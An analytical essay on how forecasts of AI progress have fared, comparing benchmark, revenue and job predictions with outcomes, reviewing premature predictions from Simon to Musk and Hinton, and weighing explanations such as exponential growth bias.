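In October 2026 Todd judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most over the previous eighteen months. He thought AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been a little too optimistic. He was also fairly critical of his own forecasts. The table shows the forecasts he compared with results.

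| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, above most of the panel | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd, well above the panel's average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 4% | 5.7% |
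| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Leading AI companies' revenue, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | not yet known |

The table mostly shows underestimates, and some are so large that they are hard to dismiss. Even *AI 2027*, which forecast faster progress overall than occurred, was far too low on revenue. But the rows are not all independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all jumped because the same models got better at long chains of reasoning, and the three revenue rows all depend on the same few companies. Todd also picked a period in which AI progress sped up. He agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth or jobs by now.

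Counting errors early can also make forecasts look too low overall. Most of these questions come due at the end of 2026. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a score passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. If half of a hundred forecasts for 2030 were going to prove too low and half too high, a tally in 2026 would find a few already exceeded and none shown to be too high, which would wrongly suggest that the forecasters always guessed low. The only one of his forecasts that Todd thinks might prove too high, the $225 billion, is still open for this reason.

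All the AI Digest's questions resolved at the end of 2025, so its results don't have this problem. Of the seven forecasts in the first table above, three were clearly too low, two were too high and two were almost exactly right. The forecasts were slightly more often too low than too high, even though the forecasters had started out expecting more of AI than nearly anyone else.

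## Predictions about AI that came too early

The recent forecasts that underestimated AI progress were mostly about test scores. Predictions of when machines would match people or take over a particular job have usually been too early, and some came from leading experts in the technology.

### Human-level machines within a generation

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts, traces it to 1960. No such machine existed by 1985, the later of the two possible deadlines.

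In his next sentence, Simon more cautiously predicted that people would keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level machines at all. Simon's prediction in a 1957 talk that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years is easier to grade. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

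The other famous example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other problems, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But in 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

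Researchers who weren't writing for the public were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds these answers more pessimistic than six early public statements, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that people who make public statements about AI name earlier dates than similar people do in surveys. A history based on quotations therefore exaggerates the field's optimism. Even so, nearly three in five of the scientists surveyed in 1972 wrongly expected human-level machines by 2022.

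### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study such predictions systematically, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's date if the prediction combined several opinions.

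Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories. One is that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it. The other theory, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

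Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions about AI were no different from anyone else's. They read a spreadsheet column as marking experts, but it recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so the same person could appear in both groups, as Ray Kurzweil did. Both accept the correction, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* In Armstrong's new breakdown, the people closest to the goal were the most hopeful, with 54% of those working specifically on general machine intelligence choosing dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else.

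A forecaster who extends a steady trend gets the same date every year, so extending a trend can't explain a date that is always twenty years off. Armstrong and Sotala mention a less flattering explanation, that a predictor who says twenty years can claim the work matters now with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

The fifteen failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Until human-level AI arrives, a predicted arrival date can be proven too early but not too late. Forecasts of test scores have the opposite problem, because the low ones are proven wrong first.

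### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he then added that it might take ten, according to Inside Story.

Both deadlines have passed or are passing, and radiologists are in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) cites a count that rose by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. Headcount alone is weak evidence of demand because the number of training places limits it, but pay and vacancies also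 suggest that demand is strong. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 jobs were open in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites official projections that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's remarks in 2016, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was partly right. A model released in 2017 could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes later products that beat radiologists at hundreds of diseases in benchmark tests. These products often do worse in hospitals than in the tests. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis.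 Even if he meant only that, the advice was bad, because doctors who began the five- or six-year training in 2016 finished it during a shortage.

Machines are only now starting to read scans alone. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening images are normal. The clearance covers only organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the system doesn't class as clearly normal. American regulators are at an earlier stage. In late November they gave priority status to software that drafts radiology reports, according to a company statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

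### Driverless cars

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has made the best-documented series of promises that came too early. The first three rows come from Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, the fourth from CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019), and the last from CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026).

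| When he spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| April 2017 | Drivers can fall asleep at the wheel | About 2019 |
| February 2018 | The coast-to-coast drive, again | Three to six months |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| July 2025 | Driverless rides for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 |

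Tesla missed these dates, and in June 2026 CleanTechnica reported that Musk's predictions were still off. The predictions were all too early, and after the second or third miss he had good reason to allow for delay, so the errors meet the test for bias. But they come from one man who was also selling the cars, so they are better evidence about Musk than about how people in general judge AI.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that the public can ride in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles its cars now drive are without a passenger. A prediction in 2016 that robotaxis would be an ordinary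 sight in a dozen cities ten years later would have been right, but it would have seemed pessimistic at the time.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The AI Forecast Ledger, which uses AI models to check its verdicts, marks the 90% forecast as missed.

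Anthropic has since reported a figure that resembles Amodei's. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If Amodei meant his own company, he was no more than a year late. If he meant code in general, which is the natural reading, this figure can't show whether he was right, because Anthropic makes one of the leading coding tools and its engineers have unusually good access to it and unusually strong reasons to use it.

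The share is also a poor measure of how much human work Claude replaced. According to the same filing, the daily amount of code per engineer is over 45 times its 2024 level. If each engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, Claude would account for 44 parts in every 45, or 98%, although nobody had written any less. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, so Claude has clearly replaced some of their work, but one can't work out how much from the percentage. Also, 45 times as much code is not 45 times as much useful software. In September 2026, Anthropic tried to estimate how much of its research and development Claude led, using ratings from its own models, and got 26% for August.

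### Agents in the workforce

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post called *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger also grades this as missed. The forecast is hard to grade because he wrote "may", and because a single agent doing paid work would satisfy the first half.

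The Remote Labor Index suggests how far off Altman was. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, so agents could do almost none of this work at the end of 2025, his deadline. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. By then, his forecast looked early rather than silly. However, freelance projects are easier to hand over than whole jobs, because the client has already written down what they want.

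Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That forecast isn't due until about 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently stressed that AI may transform and expand some work.

The Ledger lists one hit and four misses among its settled forecasts. This isn't a fair sample, because the site collects the loudest public predictions, and the people who make them tend to promise a lot. The hit was the 2025 gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

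### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also overrate how much AI is helping them now. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks their projects needed, typically about two hours long. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a popular AI code editor with Claude models from early 2025.

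| Source of the estimate | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

After the trial, the programmers still believed AI had made them faster, though it had slowed them down. They knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. The trial had only 16 programmers, and the estimated slowdown ranges from 2% to 39%, so it is good evidence that AI didn't deliver the expected gain but weaker evidence that it caused a large slowdown.

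METR began a bigger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both ranges included no effect. Many more programmers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the measured gain is likely too small. METR thought AI was likely speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considered its data too unreliable to show by how much, and redesigned the experiment.

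The programmers' expectation of 24% may have become roughly accurate about a year after they first held it. But it was wrong in early 2025, and a company that cut staff because of it would have fallen behind.

### Effects on the economy

Economists disagreed widely about how much AI would raise productivity. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that it could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, once companies used it widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise a broader measure of productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over a decade.

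So far, official productivity growth looks ordinary. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s. This doesn't refute Goldman's estimate, which applies only once AI is widely adopted. A small gain would also be hard to see because the figure fluctuates a good deal.

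AI has affected the economy more through construction than through use. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The investment is huge, but most of it is spent on imports. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

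Many forecasters got this right, as Todd acknowledges, including people whose forecasts of test scores were far too low.

### Why use lags ability

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three stages. It cites the 2023 survey by Grace's team, in which AI researchers predicted that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. The paper attributes this 69-year gap partly to deployment. But the survey told respondents to think about feasibility in both cases, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording. Radiology is better evidence about delays, because Mousa documents them in detail.

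Reliability is the most basic problem. A radiology tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Of the models whose test sites were reported in 2024, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurred images and ambiguous cases, so the tools do best on the easy scans that doctors already read well.

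People also use a tool differently in a clinic than in a trial. In the 1990s, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms improved doctors' accuracy in trials, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks caught barely half the cancers, while others who read the same films without them caught 68%. Many of those who saw the marks seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Clinics adopted the software quickly but the benefit never came, so counting users would also have given the wrong answer.

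Regulators have stricter requirements for software that reads scans without a physician. In the United States, such software must be able to reject any scan that is blurred or of a kind it can't read reliably. A company that retrains its model must get new approval, so approved products fall behind the best ones. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

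Someone also has to pay when the software is wrong. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program can harm thousands of patients. One of the few systems cleared to work alone checks diabetics' eyes, and its maker had to offer to cover the damages itself.

Even software without these problems would do only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If a machine took over all of that, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. But if cheaper reading led doctors to order 56% more scans, and the remaining work grew in proportion, the hospitals would need all 100 again. Imaging use per insured American patient rose by slightly more than that, 60%, from 2000 to 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital systems. To save labour, a hospital has to reorganise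 the other 64% of the work, which a better image model doesn't do.

Gans goes too far in arguing that if AI hasn't displaced radiologists, whose work is so exposed to it, other jobs should be safer. Radiologists are also unusually well protected by licences, insurance rules and the way Medicare pays. Programmers have none of these protections, and companies can give them new tools the week the tools are released.

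### Late or wrong

Some predictions about AI came true later than forecast. A computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon had allowed. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and at his own company this took at most eighteen. Such delays can be measured, as *AI 2027* did when it graded the pace of its own scenario.

But almost any failed prediction can be excused as too early, so the excuse should count only if the outcome has since happened or there is a measured trend towards it. Robotaxis meet this condition because Waymo's rides can be counted, though Musk's prediction was about a different company. Machines that read mammograms alone are beginning to meet it. Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than sixty years have passed, and for every practical purpose he has been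 wrong throughout, even if such machines are eventually built.

Some early predictions can do harm even if they later come true, because they came with advice. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. If AI reads every scan in 2035, he will have been too early about the technology, but a hospital that took his advice would still have spent the years in between short of radiologists.

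## Why forecasts of AI ran low

Forecasters mostly guessed too low on AI test scores and AI companies' revenue, and people do misjudge exponential growth, but neither fact shows that the misjudgement caused the low forecasts. That causal link is the fourth premise of the argument, and few researchers have tested it directly. But many forecasters have written down how they reached their numbers, and they rarely give straight-line thinking as a reason.

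### Experiments on AI and growth together

Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) is the most direct attempt to explain the low forecasts. They ran two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. They conclude that people underestimate AI because they misjudge exponential growth, and that people reject unpleasant consequences of rapid progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), had already tested both ideas in six studies with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

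In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers would first do, or had first done, each of 12 tasks. He counted four as already done. The median participant expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, though one had done so earlier in 2017. The median answer for identifying types of cancer in patients was 2030, but Meikle dated that achievement to 2016. For each of these four tasks, between 5% and 15% of participants said computers would never do it.

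These people underrated AI mostly because they didn't know what it had already done, not because they misjudged how fast it was improving. They could have understood exponential growth perfectly and still not known that a computer had already won at poker.

In another study, 455 people guessed how much a dollar in the bank would grow to. When it earned 50% a year for twenty years, 98% guessed too low. But none of the six studies covered both growth rates and AI, so they don't show whether the people who misjudge growth most also expect the least from AI.

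One study went against the theory. Meikle gave each of 388 people one of two questions that AI experts had answered in surveys between 2009 and 2013. Some named the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person. Their median was 2040, while the experts' was 2045. The rest named the year by which a computer would have an even chance of passing as human in an hour of typed conversation. Their median was 2030, while the experts' was 2040. By the time they answered, the laypeople had seen more AI progress than the experts had, but they did not forecast slower change.

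The evidence that people reject unwelcome conclusions is better, though the effect is small. Meikle split 802 people into two groups. He asked one group how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year, then showed them what their answers implied in fifty years. Someone who said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The other group answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

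On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement with the result was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among those who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. All four averages are above the midpoint, so on the whole people accepted what followed from their own figures, though a little less readily when it meant machines overtaking humans.

People could also reasonably disagree with the result of the growth rate they chose. The available rates jumped from 1% to 25%, so someone who believed in 10% had to pick one of those. Over fifty years, annual growth of 10% multiplies a quantity by 117, while 25% multiplies it by 70,000. Someone who sees the result and decides they picked the wrong rate is right to reject a premise that leads to an absurd conclusion.

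In a further study, 639 people rated how much they agreed with predictions, such as that computers will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Average agreement was 4.16 when the prediction stood alone, 4.15 when Meikle added a pleasant consequence and 3.66 when he added an unpleasant one such as mass unemployment. Dislike may explain the drop, but the unpleasant versions also made extra claims that people could doubt on their merits. Meikle predicted that dislike would make people misjudge growth more, but his last study, with 909 people, didn't find this.

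(Even people who study this get caught. The university's article quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to "more than 184 billion dollars". It comes to about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.)

This is weak evidence about real forecasts. Meikle's participants earned 10 to 30 cents and had no data on AI, while members of a forecasting panel start from a recent figure and can look up the trend.

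### Reasons that forecasters gave

A few dozen of the AI Digest's 421 respondents explained their forecasts for 2025. Their explanations are the closest thing to a record of how people arrived at forecasts that later proved too low. They don't prove why respondents chose their numbers, since people can find good arguments for a number that just felt right.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI thinks this had two main causes. Some respondents didn't extend the trend and only said that the benchmark looked hard. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Neither cause is a mistake in extending the trend.

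Many respondents did extend the revenue trend, by doubling or tripling an outdated figure. This was exponential growth, but at too low a rate. Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87% for the machine learning and software benchmarks, so respondents were overconfident about revenue but not about the benchmarks.

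Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much a starting figure can matter. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%, and the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result. After OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, the median forecast rose to about 10% above the result. Epoch AI's analyst had expected the score to exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and thinks he read too much into o3. If forecasters had a fixed habit of guessing low, one announcement wouldn't have moved the median from below the result to above it.

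### How Todd explains his own errors

In a list of what he got wrong, Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one.

Suppose someone forecast METR's time horizons by averaging the growth rates of the old trend, a doubling every seven months, and the new one, a doubling every four. That gives about 2.4 doublings a year, against 3 on the new trend. If the new trend held, the forecast would be about half the actual value after eighteen months. Averaging was a sensible hedge when the fast trend was a year old, and it resembled the trend damping that works so well on business data. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to the chance of progress speeding up again, the same neglect Ostinelli and Luna found in their experiments.

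His other admission supports the usual explanation, that people expect progress to follow a straight line. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He made this mistake even though he writes about AI for a living and was accused of believing company hype. His corrected rule also fails at high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. But he says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved, so the habit can't have been very deeply ingrained.

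### Believing that a task needs human insight

Todd's low forecast for the Millennium Prize problems came partly from expecting a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Someone who expects AI to stall at that gap won't be persuaded by how fast it has improved so far, so this reason for a low forecast has nothing to do with misjudging growth curves.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, expressed the same belief in an interview the institute published. He thought benchmarks were an uncertain guide to the Millennium problems because those need "intense, deep thought, over very long time spans". He also reminded himself that what is hard for people may be easy for a machine, and his forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median.

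Similar beliefs lowered forecasts in other fields. AI Digest respondents who gave low forecasts on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, tended to say that it required a skill with images that language models lack, though a system can do much of it by typing commands. Respondents also doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have reached that level within the year. These forecasts may have been low because people judge an AI system by what makes a task easy or hard for a human, a habit that Dreyfuss and Raux studied in *Human Learning about AI* (2024).

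Of the possible causes, this one best explains the largest miss, which was AI researchers' forecast that AI would solve famous mathematical problems in about 2050. The growth of computing power and test scores did not imply a wait that long.

### Fine print and distrust

Some forecasts were low because the question was narrower than it sounds. The panel counted a Millennium problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland noticed this and gave a 2% chance for 2027. Although OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, his 2% will probably still turn out to be a good forecast, and it isn't evidence that he underrated AI.

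He also had to decide how much to believe Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. At the start of 2025, Hassabis had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland said a forecaster is "a bullshit filter, essentially". It was fair to discount this prediction, given how chief executives' predictions about self-driving cars and AI agents had gone. A rival laboratory produced the proof about twenty months later.

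Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise. Driverless taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Mayland extended the exponential correctly, but his forecast was still far below the median expert's because he thought city-by-city regulation and the need to build the cars would prevent faster growth.

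### Reputation and dislike

Forecasters may also predict less progress than they expect, to avoid looking foolish. Todd says that many people accused his March 2025 article of buying into company hype, and he now thinks it was too cautious. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Forecasters who see such exchanges can tell that predicting too much progress gets mocked. But nobody has measured how much this fear lowers their forecasts, and members of the public gave later dates than the experts for long software tasks, even though they risk nothing by sounding silly in a survey.

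The expert panel's answers from spring 2026 fit Meikle's theory about dislike. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The superforecasters also expected the fastest progress on long software tasks, and the public expected the slowest. But three groups are not many, and the AI Digest's respondents don't fit the theory. Most of them saw a serious risk of catastrophe, yet they expected faster progress than almost anyone. People who dread an outcome may follow it more closely than people who don't.

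### Whether a straight line gives the forecasts people made

The fourth premise can also be tested numerically. The panel knew that METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Suppose it had doubled over the previous four months, as the faster trend implies. The table compares what several methods would have predicted with what each group forecast.

| Method or group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
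|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours | 2027 |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | 2027 |
| Straight line from the last four months | 3.1 hours | 2029 |
| 1975 laboratory model (α = 1, β = 0.2) | 2.0 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The public's forecast for December almost exactly matches the straight line, but their date for reaching eight hours is eight years later than the straight line gives and seven years later than the laboratory model gives. The experts' date matches the laboratory model, but that model predicts they would have said 2 hours for December, and they said 3.4. Superforecasters beat the straight line on both questions.

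So no single error of the kind psychologists have measured explains both of the experts' answers, or both of the public's. Both groups may have based their near-term answer on the latest figure and their long-term answer on a general sense of how long technology takes. This is only a guess, because group medians can hide many different methods, but it fits the numbers better than straight-line thinking does.

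### The same people, early and late

The ranking of groups by how fast they expect AI to progress keeps changing. If people had a fixed tendency to underrate fast change, one would expect the groups most prone to it to consistently forecast slower progress than the rest.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance given to four AI test results that happened (2022) | – | 24.6% | 9.7% |
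| AI completes 8-hour software tasks (2026) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Most of the panel agrees that human-level AI exists, if that happens by 2100 (2026) | – | 2050 | 2047 |
| Three companies of five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |

The question about tiny companies comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. On that question, the public made the boldest forecasts and superforecasters the most cautious, the reverse of their order on software tasks. In the panel's February 2026 survey, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), superforecasters were the boldest group about AI's skill at forecasting and expected it to beat them by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters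 on ForecastBench* suggests that even 2028 may be too late.

The public does not expect human-level AI to come late. This counts against the possibility that everyone has the bias and that other differences determine which groups forecast earlier. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports a survey of 2,000 Americans. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. When GovAI combined the answers by the method that Katja Grace's team had used for AI researchers, the public gave even odds by 2026 and the researchers by 2061. The researchers had answered about a stricter definition, but GovAI doubts that wording explains a gap of 35 years. Respondents with degrees in computing or engineering expected these machines somewhat later than the rest did.

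The public's predicted date has now arrived, but the best AI agents still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Later surveys found even bolder forecasts. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023 the median American adult expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The survey didn't define these terms and invited people to guess.

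Americans in 2023 expected superintelligence by 2028, while Americans in 2026 expected that AI would not reliably do a day's programming until 2037. The samples differ, but it is hard to see how the same method of extrapolation could give both answers. The 2023 respondents were probably reacting to a term they knew from films and headlines. If most people form their views of AI this way, their forecasts are not extrapolations at all.

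### The charge of bias

People worried about AI often say that others are too biased to see the danger. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a researcher describes drafting a 2018 overview of the biases likely to distort judgements of the risk, then cutting it because a prospective co-author feared that AI academics wouldn't know the field. By contrast, Epoch AI's analyst says economists frequently accuse him of being a "technologist" who overrates his own technology. He admits that the AI Digest respondents' overly high forecast of public concern looks a bit like that.

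Either charge may be true of particular people, but neither shows how fast AI is moving. Suppose a sceptic expects a benchmark score of 40% next year, and a friend convinces her that she is prone to exponential growth bias. She still wouldn't know whether to raise her forecast to 45% or 90%. To decide, she would have to look at the trend, the starting figure and whatever might speed up or slow down progress, as she would have had to do anyway. Correcting by feel can overshoot. Some AI Digest respondents reasoned that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, were on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and they forecast close to 90%. The result was 80.9%.

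The charge of bias also assumes that the other person has reasoned badly, when they may just hold a different view of history. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that the main disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes societies. A shared bias can't explain why experts in the same profession give widely different answers to the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that disagreement accounts for about half of all the variation in their forecasts.

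Accusing people of bias before the outcome is known is risky, as one of Meikle's own examples shows. He once asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself "more pessimistic than most experts" and said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. Meikle then asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, whose median answer was 2055, and he concluded from the gap that the change would come sooner than the public expected. The Mechanical Turk answer has so far been closer to the truth than Russell's, because in late 2024 driverless cars provided about one in 370 ride-hailing trips and did almost no other driving.
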